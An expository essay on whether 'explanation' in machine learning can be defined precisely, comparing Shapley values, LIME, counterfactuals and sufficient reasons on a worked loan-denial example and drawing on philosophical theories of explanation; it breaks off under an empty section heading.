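# Can "explanation" in machine learning be defined precisely enough for evaluation and regulation?

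## How machine-learning decisions are explained, and what a precise definition would have to do

Explainability is the branch of machine learning that studies how to tell people why a model produced a particular output. A machine-learning model is a mathematical function. During training, a computer adjusts the function's internal settings until its outputs fit a large set of past examples. The model's inputs, called features, are measurable facts such as a loan applicant's income or number of missed payments. Its output may be a score, such as a probability of default, or a decision based on the score, such as approval or denial. Some models combine hundreds of features through millions of settings, and nobody can tell from those settings why the model denied a particular applicant.

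Laws in Europe and the United States oblige some organisations to give reasons for machine-learning decisions, and researchers have built many methods for producing them but have not agreed on what the methods should produce. In *Position*, a conference paper calling for firmer foundations, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. About 77% proposed a new method, while 11% contained any formal definition of what the explanations were meant to achieve. These figures are rough, because a language model classified the papers and the researchers checked only 25 of its answers, agreeing with 88% of them, but the gap is too large for classification errors to explain.

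People want explanations for different reasons. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, lists developers, auditors, regulators and the people subject to AI decisions as stakeholders. Developers look for faults they can fix. An auditor may want to know whether a lender relies on something it should not, and a court may want to know whether a particular denial was lawful. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) lists three aims for the decision subject, the person about whom the system makes a decision. These are to understand the decision, to contest it, and to learn what would have to change for a better result next time.

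These interests can conflict. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings, such as a team debugging its own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a denial to a customer who may use the explanation against the bank. Much of the technical work assumes a cooperative setting. Among the 34 researchers and practitioners who answered a survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 52.9% used explanations for debugging and 8.8% for complying with regulations. The sample is very small, but the result is consistent with the view that model builders developed these tools largely for themselves and that lawyers later came to rely on them.

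### The main forms of explanation

Most of these tools produce post-hoc explanations: a separate procedure examines the finished model and gives an account of its output after the fact. The commonest kind is the feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its contribution. Many attributions rest on the Shapley value, an idea from game theory for dividing a shared cost among players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) proposed a version for machine learning, SHAP, as the common measure that several earlier methods approximate. The formula is

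$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

Here *N* is the set of all features, and *S* is any group of features that excludes feature *i*. In the Baseline Shapley version, *v(S)* is the model's output when the features in *S* have the person's actual values and the rest have the values of a reference profile, a comparison case that the user of the method picks. The bracket on the right is the change in output when feature *i* switches from its reference value to its actual value after the features in *S* have switched. The fraction is the share of all switching orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*, so the Shapley value is the feature's average effect over all orders.

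LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, computes attributions differently. The software makes many altered copies of one input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few features, to the results. Copies closer to the original count for more. The simple model approximates the complicated one near that input, and its weights are the attribution. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME gave developers useful information by showing that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which occurred in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them in the atheism class.

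A counterfactual explanation states what change to the input would have changed the decision, without giving any weights. In one example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 is told that an income of £45,000 would have led to approval. Wachter and colleagues, who give this example, say the ideal counterfactual changes the input as little as possible, but they do not prescribe a way to measure the size of a change. They recommend offering several counterfactuals where one would not help. The smallest change may be useless to the applicant, for instance if it requires being younger.

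Another form of explanation, drawn from logic, is the sufficient reason. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) defines it as a minimal set of the person's feature values that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. A decision can have several sufficient reasons. In the paper's college-admission example, Greg has passed the entrance exam, has applied before and has work experience. Passing the exam together with either of the other two would be enough to admit him. Darwiche and Hirth use the word "because" only when there is exactly one sufficient reason, so they would not say that Greg was admitted because of any one set of his characteristics. They call all the sufficient reasons, joined by "or", the complete reason.

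The alternative to all of these is an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow its decision rule. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for using such models wherever the stakes are high. One example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and Rudin reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict equally well. Rudin also argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, since one that matched the model completely would be the model. An explanation that mimics a model's predictions may also use different features from the model. It could use race where the model uses only age and criminal record, because the three are correlated.

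That argument is strongest against explanations that imitate a whole model and weaker against a counterfactual, which makes one claim about one input that anyone able to run the model can check. Rudin doesn't offer a general definition of interpretability either. On her account, what makes a model interpretable depends on the domain, so no all-purpose definition is possible.

### One denial, three exact answers

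A small example shows how much these forms of explanation can differ. A lender denies credit if the applicant has a low income or has missed a payment. The lender also records the applicant's postcode but does not use it in the decision. One applicant has a low income and has missed a payment. The reference profile has neither problem, so the lender would approve it. The decision is 1 for denial and 0 for approval.

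Three features can switch from the reference profile's values to the applicant's in six orders. In three of them, income switches before the missed payment. The output changes from 0 to 1 when income switches, and the missed payment then adds nothing. In the other three, the missed payment switches before income and accounts for the whole change. Postcode never changes the output. The Shapley values are therefore 1/2 for income, 1/2 for the missed payment and 0 for postcode.

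The formula gives the same result. For income, the empty group has a weight of 1/3 and the group containing only postcode has a weight of 1/6. Adding income to either group raises the output by 1, but it has no effect once the group includes the missed payment, so the weighted sum is 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) lists properties that make the method attractive, and three of them are enough to reach this result without the formula: an unused feature gets zero, features with interchangeable roles get equal amounts, and the amounts add up to the difference between the two outputs, which is 1.

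A counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest change that would reverse the denial. Here, that change has to fix both the low income and the missed payment, because the lender would still say no if only one were fixed.

Explaining the denial by sufficient reasons gives a different answer again. A low income and a missed payment are each a sufficient reason, because either one guarantees denial whatever the other features are.

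So the lender could tell this applicant that each fault bears half the responsibility, that both would have to be corrected for approval, or that either alone was enough for refusal. All three statements are true, and each follows exactly from a published definition. Somebody still has to decide which to give the applicant, and further study of the model won't settle that choice, because the lender's rule is already interpretable, fits in one sentence, and is fully known.

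The difference is clearer if the lender denies credit only to people who have a low income *and* a missed payment.

| | Deny if low income **or** missed payment | Deny if low income **and** missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values (income, missed payment, postcode) | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Smallest change that reverses the denial | Both faults together | Either fault alone |
| Sufficient reasons | Two: low income; missed payment | One: low income with missed payment |

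The Shapley values are identical under the two rules. An applicant who received only those numbers could not tell whether fixing one fault would be enough, which is probably what the applicant most wants to know. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) helps to explain why. It interprets a Shapley value as the average amount a feature adds to the sufficiency of a random group of other features, and averaging erases the difference between a fault that was enough by itself and one that needed another fault as well. Counterfactuals and sufficient reasons keep that difference, and their contents swap between the columns. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) gives the logic behind the swap. In addition to sufficient reasons, it lists necessary reasons, which are the smallest sets of facts essential to sustaining the decision. Under the "or" rule,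 the only necessary reason contains both faults, as does the counterfactual.

Other reasonable procedures give still other answers. Replacing each feature separately gives every feature a score of zero under the "or" rule, because no single replacement changes the decision. With the Shapley formula, all three values are zero if the reference profile also has a low income, because the lender would deny that person too, leaving no difference to divide.

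Sundararajan and Najmi found that "the Shapley value" covers many methods that give very different results. One popular variant fills in missing features from statistical patterns in the data instead of a fixed profile. When they applied it to a model of diabetes progression that used only three of ten recorded features, the other seven also received non-zero attributions. If low incomes cluster in certain postcodes, the same variant could attribute a denial partly to the applicant's postcode even though the postcode played no role in the decision.

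### Concept, specification and measure

The answers above differ for reasons that call for different remedies. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) sorts such disagreements using a scheme from the literature on measurement. People can disagree about the concept, about how to specify it for a particular use, or about the measure, which is the procedure that produces the number. The paper applies this scheme to faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour for a given input, but it also works for explanation in general.

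The conceptual dispute is over what counts as explaining a decision. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines an explanation as information that contributes to a person's understanding of the explanandum (the thing that needs explaining) in a given context and for a given goal. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) defines it as a representation of a model in a language, for an audience and a purpose. Both definitions are careful, but they leave the audience and purpose unspecified. Until someone specifies them, all three answers to the loan applicant could qualify as explanations.

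Some disagreements at this level matter in practice. Under a draft of its specification that ISO/IEC circulated in March 2025, an explanation could express either the information on which the system based its decision or a justification. The draft defined a justification as information sufficient for choosing that decision, without assuming that it had affected the system. A bank whose model had relied on postcode could therefore explain a denial by citing the applicant's low income, provided that a low income was enough to warrant denial.

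A specification supplies the details that the concept of explanation leaves open for a particular use. It states the contrast to be explained (why the applicant was denied rather than approved, and compared with whom), which changes to the input matter, and how to combine their effects into one result. The three answers in the loan example differ in their specifications, so they address different questions about the rule. They rest on the same assumption about the concept, that an explanation should be true of how the rule behaves.

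The measure comes last. An exact Shapley calculation involves eight groups for three features and more than a billion for thirty, so software samples some of the orders and estimates the rest. Two programs may then report different numbers for the same model, the same person and the same reference profile. This is ordinary error in estimating an agreed quantity, and more computing reduces it, but more computing can't resolve a difference between two analysts who chose different reference profiles. Shanklin and colleagues concede that the border is blurred in places, and that the choice of reference can fall on either side depending on the setting.

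### How precise is precise enough

How much of this a definition has to settle depends on who will use it. Researchers comparing methods need a definition that ranks any two explanations of the same output the same way, whoever applies it. For this, it is enough to stipulate a target. If the target is Shapley values computed against a stated reference profile, a method that put all the weight on income in the loan example would score lower, whereas a benchmark built on sufficient reasons would count naming income alone as correct. Both benchmarks are precise, but neither can show that its target is worth pursuing. Perhaps unsurprisingly, 44.1% of respondents to the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

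Auditors need a more precise definition than researchers do. They have to reach a verdict with whatever access to the model they have, so they need a pass mark as well as a ranking, and someone other than the audited company must settle in advance any choices the definition leaves open. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out that even a single method can return several distinct explanations for one fixed model and one case. A lender that sees them all can send out the least awkward one. A definition that leaves open the reference profile, or how to measure a change, may work well among researchers who publish their settings but still be too loose for an audit.

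A legal duty can be worded more vaguely. Courts apply words like "reasonable" without a formula, and a US creditor must state the "principal reasons" for a denial although no rule prescribes one method for selecting them. But the lender must be able to tell beforehand what would comply, a court must be able to recognise a clear breach, and compliance must give people what the law meant them to have. Clear breaches may be easier to catch than the disagreement so far suggests. If the lender in the example blamed the applicant's postcode, it would be wrong by all three definitions above, because postcode has a Shapley value of zero, no smallest change involves it, and it appears in no sufficient reason. It is much harder to say whether mentioning the income but not the missed payment would be enough.

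There are four views on where the missing precision should come from. Some think a general theory of explanation can supply the definition, because people who request an explanation always want fundamentally the same kind of thing. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, want researchers to state a formal problem for each use and accept that correctness will then mean different things in different uses. A more legal view is that the law already has a workable standard, which regulators and courts can apply to models case by case. Bordt and colleagues think regulators should often ask for other mechanisms instead, because these can serve the aims behind explanation duties better than explanations do.

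## The view that one general theory of explanation can supply the definition

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about what makes a set of true statements an explanation rather than just a description. Some writers on machine learning think this debate has already produced the definition their field lacks. People who ask why a bridge collapsed or why a bank refused a loan want to know what the outcome depended on, so one account of explanation should cover both cases.

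A trained model even looks like the easier case. Philosophers still disagree about what a law of nature is, but a model is a function, and its outputs always follow that function. Anyone who can run the model can also change one input, hold the others fixed and see what happens, which nobody can do with the bridge.

### Explanation as deduction from laws

The modern debate starts from *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948). Its first example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The column drops for a moment before it rises, because the glass warms first and expands, leaving more room inside. The mercury then warms and expands more than the glass. This explanation combines particular facts (a glass tube partly filled with mercury, hot water) with general laws about how materials expand and conduct heat. Together they entail that the column will fall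 and then rise.

Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for an explanation. The statement of what happened must follow deductively from the explanation. The explanation must include at least one general law that the deduction needs. It must be testable by observation or experiment, and it must be true. If later evidence refutes a proposed explanation, it was never a correct one, however well supported it once seemed. Philosophers call this theory the deductive-nomological account, "nomological" meaning roughly "lawful". It gives explanation and prediction the same form, since anyone who had known the facts and the laws beforehand could have predicted the event.

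In lending, the model's rule can serve as the law. The lender in the earlier example denies anyone who has a low income or has missed a payment, and the applicant has both faults. The rule and the low income together entail the denial and meet all four conditions, as do the rule and the missed payment. All four conditions still hold if the lender adds the applicant's postcode to the facts, because the deduction must require the law but not every fact.

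Critics found this defect long ago. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon. No man who regularly takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, and John Jones is a man who takes them regularly. It follows that Jones will not become pregnant, but the pills are not the reason.

Another famous counterexample concerns the direction of explanation. One can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics, and the deduction explains the shadow's length. One can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length, using the same angle and laws, but this doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. The same problem can arise in the loan example. If the lender refused somebody with a good income, the rule implies that this person has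 missed a payment, but the refusal doesn't explain the missed payment.

In a model, explanation clearly runs from the inputs to the output, even where cause and effect in the world run the other way. If a program estimates a flagpole's height from its shadow, the shadow explains the estimate but not the height. Similarly, people's spending can explain a model's estimates of their incomes, although in life income mostly explains spending. So explaining a model's output is different from explaining the fact it is meant to predict.

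### From statistics to causes

Salmon first tried to exclude irrelevant facts by means of statistics. On this account, a fact *C* is relevant to an outcome *B* within a population *A* if it changes the probability of the outcome:

$$P(B\mid A,C)\neq P(B\mid A)$$

To explain an outcome, one divides the population into groups with different probabilities of it, continues until no further division changes the probabilities, and states which group the individual belongs to. The explanation omits the pills because they don't affect a man's chance of pregnancy. In the loan example, the lender denies all applicants with at least one fault and approves all those with none, so there are two groups. The explanation also omits postcode, even if low incomes cluster in some postcodes, because postcode makes no difference within either group. But it only places the applicant among people with at least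 one fault, without distinguishing between the two faults.

Statistics also do not determine the causal structure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, one factor that causes two others can produce the same pattern of statistical relevance as a chain in which one factor causes a second, which causes a third.

Salmon later required an explanation to trace the physical processes that led to an event. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* contrasts this with Hempel's approach, which concerns only the logical form of an explanation. For Salmon, a process is causal if it can carry a mark. A scuff on a baseball stays on the ball as it moves, whereas a change to the shape of a moving shadow disappears unless somebody keeps making it.

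This account cannot separate the features of a process that matter from those that don't. A billiard cue gives the ball momentum and also leaves chalk on it. The ball carries both to the collision, but only the momentum explains where the balls go next. The same problem arises in software. A program may read an applicant's postcode, multiply it by a weight of zero and add the result to the score. A complete trace of the computation would include the postcode, even though the decision did not depend on it.

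### Explanation as an answer to "what if?"

The philosopher James Woodward based his account on dependence itself. He holds that an explanation answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different. His central notion is an intervention, a change to one variable that can affect the outcome only through that variable. Giving a drug to patients at random to test whether it works is an intervention, but observing who chooses to take it is not, because those people may differ from others in other ways.

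Woodward's definition, published in 2003, has two ingredients. To explain why a variable *Y* has the value *y*, one gives a generalisation *G* that relates changes in *X* to changes in *Y*, and states that *X* actually has the value *x*. *X* may be a single variable or several together. This is an explanation if and only if three conditions hold:

- the statements are true, or approximately true;
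- according to *G*, *Y* takes the value *y* when an intervention sets *X* to *x*;
- there is at least one other value of *X* for which *G* correctly gives a different value of *Y*.

The translation to machine learning is direct. Let *b* be the model, *X*₁ the actual input, and δ the amount of error that we are willing to tolerate. A generalisation *G* explains the output if

$$G(X_1)=b(X_1)\pm\delta \quad\text{and}\quad G(X_2)=b(X_2)\pm\delta \ \text{ for some } X_2 \text{ with } b(X_2)\neq b(X_1)$$

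An explanation of a model is a rule that holds for the actual case and for at least one case that would have turned out differently.

This excludes several things that researchers commonly call explanations. Feature attributions don't qualify, because a list of numbers contains no rule for what happens when a feature changes. In the loan example, changing the lender's "or" to an "and" changes the answers to the applicant's what-if questions but leaves the Shapley values the same. A defender of the definition can accept this and still value attributions as a way to find faults. For example, a heat map can show that an image classifier relies on the sky when it should be detecting a tank.

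A counterfactual without a rule also fails. Suppose a baseball breaks a window. We learn something from hearing that a slower ball would not have broken it, because we fill in the rule that glass breaks above a certain speed of impact. But hearing that the window would have survived if the Earth had been much heavier tells us almost nothing, unless somebody adds that stronger gravity would have pulled the ball to the ground first. An applicant who hears that an income of £45,000 would have led to approval also fills in a rule, probably that any higher income would too, but that guess may be wrong if the model is complicated.

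Even tools that produce both rules and counterfactuals can leave some cases unexplained. LORE, for example, might report that a bank denies loans to clerks under 26 who have an income of 800 and no car, and separately that the bank would grant the loan at an income above 900. The applicant still does not know whether the bank would grant it at 850.

### Better and worse explanations

The definition sets a low minimum, so its defenders add standards for comparing the explanations that meet it. They call one explanation deeper than another if it correctly answers more what-if questions. It can do so by being more accurate, having a broader scope, or using more abstract variables.

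A well-known example of abstraction is a pigeon trained to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a scarlet card, "because the card was scarlet" is true, but "because it was red" is a better explanation, since it also covers crimson cards. The same principle works sensibly for loan refusals. "Your income was below £45,000" is a better explanation than "your income was £30,000", because it also covers applicants with other incomes below that threshold.

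However, an explanation can be too abstract. Suppose the variable "stimulating" applies to red cards, food and tickles on the chin, all of which make the pigeon peck. It is more abstract than "red" but explains less. To rule out such variables, the account also requires specificity. If the card's being red guarantees the peck regardless of food or tickling, then "red" is more specific than "stimulating", and we should prefer it. A lender's phrase such as "unsatisfactory credit file" similarly groups different faults together, and specificity gives a principled reason to reject it when the applicant's only fault is a low income.

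The standard has a problem when an applicant has two faults. "Low income" is still more specific than "at least one fault", since a low income guarantees denial whatever the payment record. But "low income" alone no longer explains the denial by Woodward's definition, because raising the applicant's income would leave the missed payment and the denial in place. It therefore fails the minimum test, which the vaguer "at least one fault" passes. Listing income and payments together avoids this problem, so the best answer is to give the applicant the whole rule. That is easy when the rule is one sentence long, but much harder when the model has hundreds of features.

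When the whole rule is too long to give, someone has to choose an approximation, and its accuracy depends on which applicants it is measured on. Suppose that 70% of applicants have neither a low income nor a missed payment, 20% have only a low income, 5% have only a missed payment, and 5% have both. The simplified rule "denied if income is low" is right for 95% of them, and "denied if a payment was missed" is right for 80%. At a lender whose applicants mostly have good incomes and poor payment records, the second rule would be the more accurate one. The 95% rule also misleads our applicant on the point that matters most, because it implies that a higher income would have been enough for approval.

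Breadth creates a different problem, because a broad explanation can be of little use to the person affected. Researchers found an image classifier that recognised the tench, a freshwater fish, by detecting human fingers, because anglers like to hold up a tench for the camera. One explanation is that the fingers appeared with the fish in the training photographs, so relying on them was an easy way to be accurate. This explanation is very broad because it applies to many other models, including a hiring system that rejects women because the successful engineers in its data were men. A woman rejected by that system would learn little from it about her own application, though a developer could use it to choose better training data. Anyone who counts breadth as a virtue must also decide which other models are similar enough to count, and the account has no rule for that.

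### Two causes at once

Lawyers often test for causation by asking whether the outcome would have happened but for the alleged cause. When two faults are each enough for denial, this but-for test names neither. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, computer scientists who study causation, published definitions in 2005 that deal with such cases. They describe a situation by variables and equations. For the loan, let *I* be 1 if income is low, *M* be 1 if there is a missed payment and *D* be 1 if the lender denies credit:

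$$D = I \lor M,\qquad I=1,\; M=1$$

Changing *I* to 0 leaves *D* at 1, because *M* is still 1. Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition allows the tester to change other variables when examining a suspected cause, as long as the outcome still occurs when the suspected cause keeps its actual value. So the tester may set *M* to 0. The denial then occurs if *I* is 1 but not if *I* is 0, which makes the low income an actual cause. By the same reasoning, the missed payment is also an actual cause.

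In 2015 Halpern revised the definition to handle other difficult cases. Under the revised definition, the tester may hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. With *M* fixed at 1, changing *I* does not remove the denial. Only changing both variables does, so the pair is the cause and each fault is only part of it. Both definitions are exact and come from the same research programme, but they give different results for an example with a one-line rule.

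Halpern and Pearl also define explanation, and here they bring in the listener. Let *K* be the set of situations that the listener considers possible. A fact explains an outcome relative to *K* if:

- the outcome occurs in every situation in *K*, so the listener already accepts that it happened;
- the fact causes the outcome in every situation in *K* where the fact is true;
- the fact contains nothing superfluous;
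- the fact is true in some situations in *K* and false in others, so it is news to the listener.

Suppose an applicant knows the lender's rule and knows her income is low, but has forgotten a missed payment. Under the 2005 definition of cause, the missed payment explains the denial to her and the low income does not. Someone with the same file who remembers the missed payment, but doesn't realise that the lender would class her income as low, would get the low income as the explanation instead. If she knows both facts, neither tells her anything new. Halpern and Pearl allow for this by letting an explanation include information about the equations. Real applicants usually know their own finances better than they know the lender's rule, so this definition, like Woodward's, often leads to a statement of the rule.

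### Reasons that guarantee the decision

Logicians and computer scientists have revived the deductive approach in a stricter form, the sufficient reason. Let *f* be the model, *x* the person's feature values, *z* any other combination of values and *N* the set of all features. Then a set of features *S* is a sufficient reason if

$$f(x_S, z_{N\setminus S}) = f(x)\ \text{ for every possible } z$$

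and no smaller set contained in *S* has the same property. This is a deductive-nomological explanation with the model as its law. The requirement that nothing be removable gets rid of the postcode, and would get rid of John Jones's pills.

One way to find a sufficient reason is to fix all the person's features, then release them one at a time, fixing a feature again if the decision is no longer guaranteed without it. The procedure is exact, but its result depends on the order of release, which somebody has to choose. In the loan example, releasing income first leaves the missed payment as the reason, while releasing the missed payment first leaves the low income.

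It can also take a great deal of computation. Each step must check that no combination of values for the released features would change the decision. With 25 yes-or-no features released, there are 33,554,432 combinations. For a decision tree, a program can avoid checking every combination by looking only at the branches that remain open. For neural networks, the check is coNP-complete, which means that every known method takes exponentially long in the worst case, and finding the smallest sufficient reason is harder still. A lender could therefore accept this definition in good faith and be unable to compute the explanations it requires.

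The definition also depends on which combinations of features count as possible. If they include a 19-year-old with thirty years of loan repayments, the model's behaviour on a person who cannot exist may prevent a set of features from counting as sufficient. If an analyst excludes such combinations, the analyst's view of what is realistic becomes part of the definition.

The accounts give these answers for the applicant with both faults:

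| Account | Deny if low income **or** missed payment | Deny if low income **and** missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive-nomological | Either fault, with or without idle facts | Both faults, with or without idle facts |
| Statistical relevance | Being in the group with at least one fault | Being in the group with both faults |
| But-for test | Neither fault | Each fault |
| Halpern and Pearl, 2005 | Each fault | Each fault |
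| Halpern's 2015 revision | The pair of faults | Each fault |
| Woodward | The rule, with income and payments together | The rule, with either feature or both |
| Sufficient reasons | Each fault | The pair of faults |

None of the theories that came after the deductive-nomological account treats the postcode as affecting the decision. That agreement is useful, but the theories still differ on whether an explanation in the "or" rule case should name one fault, both or neither.

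### The pragmatist objection

Some philosophers think the search for a single account was a mistake. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatics of Explanation*, argued that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that the question's wording does not settle what someone is asking. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may mean why Adam and not someone else, why the apple and not another fruit, or why he ate it instead of giving it back. "He was hungry" answers only the last of these.

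Van Fraassen identifies a why-question by three things:

$$Q=\langle P_k,\,X,\,R\rangle$$

*P*ₖ is the topic, the fact to be explained. *X* is the contrast class, which contains the topic and its alternatives. *R* is the relevance relation, which determines what kind of reason counts. A direct answer asserts that the topic is true, that the alternatives are false, and that some further fact, which stands in relation *R* to the topic and its alternatives, is true.

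A denied applicant's question can vary in each of these ways. She might be asking why the lender refused her rather than approving her, or why it refused her rather than offering a smaller loan. She might also ask why it refused her rather than her brother, but that question does not arise if the lender refused him too. The relevance relation can vary even when the contrast stays the same. Van Fraassen imagines a father who asks his son why the porch light is on. "Because the switch is closed" is impudent if the father wants to know whether they are expecting guests, but a proper answer if the two of them are rewiring the house. An applicant might likewise want to know which of her features mattered, or why the lender thinks those features ought to matter.

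Van Fraassen adapts the flagpole example into a story about a tower to show how much explanation depends on context. A guest at a French country house complains that the tower's shadow spoils the terrace. The owner replies that he built the tower to a height that honours Marie Antoinette, and that its height determines the length of the shadow. A maid says instead that the owner killed a woman he loved and vowed that the shadow would cover the terrace where he had first declared his love, so the tower had to be that tall. In her story, the shadow seems to explain the height. Van Fraassen concludes that the direction of explanation depends on what people want to know, and that explanation is a relation between a theory, a fact and a context.

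Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, apply this kind of argument to automated decisions. They argue that telling a loan applicant the algorithm returned a "no" gives a reason, but explains no more than saying "because I said so" to a child who is refused a second sweet. They offer five answers to why a car is red, including the wavelength of the light it reflects, the owner's favourite colour, and the fact that the dealer had only red cars when the owner bought it. Each answer is a reason, but whether it is an explanation depends on who is asking.

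Besold and Uckelman set three conditions of their own: the reason must be relevant to the purpose of the question, enable the hearer to act in a more informed way, and be at least approximately true. Because the first two depend on what is in the hearer's mind, Besold and Uckelman conclude that nobody can determine whether something is an explanation for somebody else, and that no single output of a decision system is sure to explain the decision to everyone. If they are right, an auditor could never certify an explanation from the documents alone.

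### The reply, and what it leaves open

An interventionist can accept that people's interests determine which question is asked but deny that they determine which answers are correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that traditional theories have no difficulty with interests that only specify more exactly what somebody wants explained. Once a loan applicant asks why the lender denied rather than approved her, and which features she would have had to change, the answer depends on the model and not on her state of mind or the lender's.

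Philip Kitcher and Salmon pointed out that, in the maid's version of the tower story, the owner's desire for a shadow of a particular length explains the tower's height. That desire came before the tower and the shadow came after it, so the story is not a case of an effect explaining its own cause.

Kitcher and Salmon also objected more generally that van Fraassen puts no limits on the relevance relation, so any true statement could explain any other. For example, one could define a relation of "astral influence" and explain the time of a person's death by the positions of the planets. Van Fraassen can answer that accepted science rules out astral influence, but then accepted science, more than his theory, determines what counts as an explanation. Lending would need a similar limit from another source, since the lender could otherwise choose whichever relation suited it. The dispute among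 philosophers continues in *What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?* (2020), which rejects the combined thesis that the truth of an explanation depends on a relevance relation and a contrast that context selects.

The same reply works in part against Besold and Uckelman. Most of their answers about the car belong to different contrasts, and each can be tested, for example by asking whether the owner would have bought a blue car if the dealer had stocked one. Woodward's first condition also allows the approximate truth they tolerate. They are right that a true answer can be useless to someone who doesn't understand it. But an auditor can test whether a statement is correct without testing whether it enlightens a particular person. Halpern and Pearl's set *K* would make enlightenment partly testable too, if a regulator is willing to stipulate what a typical applicant knows.

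The reply succeeds as philosophy only by handing the choice of question to somebody else.

That concession matters a great deal for regulation. Explanations that meet different definitions answer different questions about the lender's rule, and no theory of explanation determines which question the lender must answer for the two-fault applicant.

The choice of variables is open in the same way. Halpern and Pearl's definitions apply only after somebody has written down the variables and equations. Suppose the lender buys a credit score from another company and feeds it to its model as a single feature. The explanation could be that the score was too low, if the score is a variable, or that the applicant missed a payment in March, if the variables are the data behind the score. Both satisfy Woodward's definition. Preferring the more abstract variable would favour the score, which is less useful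 to an applicant who wants to dispute the record.

Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, shows how far this freedom extends. In the paper's example, an algorithm recommends rejecting Nora, a competent job applicant, and she wants to know why. Kasirzadeh divides the process into five stages: the training data, the learning process, the learned function, the representation of Nora as a set of measured features, and the output. Each stage raises its own why-question, such as whether the recommendation would have been different if the training data had included other people, or if the designers had measured other things about Nora. Most explanation methods address only the learned function and the output.

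Kasirzadeh adds that mathematical facts help to explain a prediction, as the law of large numbers helps to explain how insurers can pool risks. This is awkward for an account based on interventions, because nobody can intervene on a theorem. An interventionist can answer that designers choose which mathematics to use, and that they can change the error measure and retrain the model. This answer accounts for the role of design decisions in explaining a prediction, but not for the role of the theorem.

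Under Woodward's definition, a correct answer can come from any stage where someone can make a change and observe the result. The definition doesn't rank the stages, and neither do the standards of depth, because they include no rule for weighing accuracy, breadth and abstraction against one another. Van Fraassen had the same difficulty explaining what makes one answer better than another, and doubted that combining the criteria into a single score had any value. Nora may want to know what to change in her next application, while an investigator may suspect that the training data contained hardly anyone like her. The definition would let an employer give either of them a correct explanation meant for the other.

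## The view that explanation must be defined separately for each purpose

One response is to define "explanation" separately for each use. Haufe and colleagues compare three people who ask for an explanation. A regulator wants to know whether sex or race unduly affects a hiring model's decisions. A doctor wants to be sure that a clinical model relies only on biologically relevant features. A developer wants to know which features a model uses, so that the team can drop the rest. A list of those features would be enough for the developer, but the regulator still would not know how sex affects the hiring decisions, and the doctor still would not know why a feature is associated with the disease.

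Haufe and colleagues therefore want researchers to begin with what people need to know, state it as a formal problem, and only then design a method. Researchers should then analyze the method mathematically and test it on artificial data for which the right answer is known. Haufe and colleagues complain that most methods were developed in the opposite order. The paper that introduced LIME, for example, never states which features would be the correct ones to highlight, so the algorithm itself defines what "important" means.

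### How rarely researchers define the target

The survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues suggests that this complaint is fair. It covers 617 papers from six editions of three machine-learning conferences between 2023 and 2025. The researchers searched abstracts for words such as "explainable", then used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, to select the relevant papers and answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each. Only 11% of the papers included a study with human users, while 56% tested whether explanations were faithful to the model. Only 11% contained a formal definition. If those figures are right, at least 45% tested explanations without formally defining what an explanation should achieve.

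The language model had a 12% error rate in the researchers' small hand check, which is as large as the share of papers with a formal definition. If every error were an overlooked definition, the true share would be about 23%, and if every error were a definition wrongly counted, it could be close to zero. Either way, only a minority of papers have a formal definition. The figure for user studies covers only machine-learning conferences, since the survey left out those on human-computer interaction, where such studies are more common.

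The same team's questionnaire went to "researchers and practitioners", but 70.6% of the 34 people in the main analysis worked in universities. Twenty-four had used feature attributions, and between them they named 16 different techniques. Respondents more often chose a method because it was easy to implement (52.9%) or popular (47.1%) than because rigorous research supported it (29.4%). While 44.1% did not know how to check an explanation's quality, 76.5% said that explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. At least seven people must have given both answers, and it is unclear how they could tell that explanations had helped. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied users may have been more likely to reply, and that earlier research found practitioners who were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

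### Definitions with blanks to fill in

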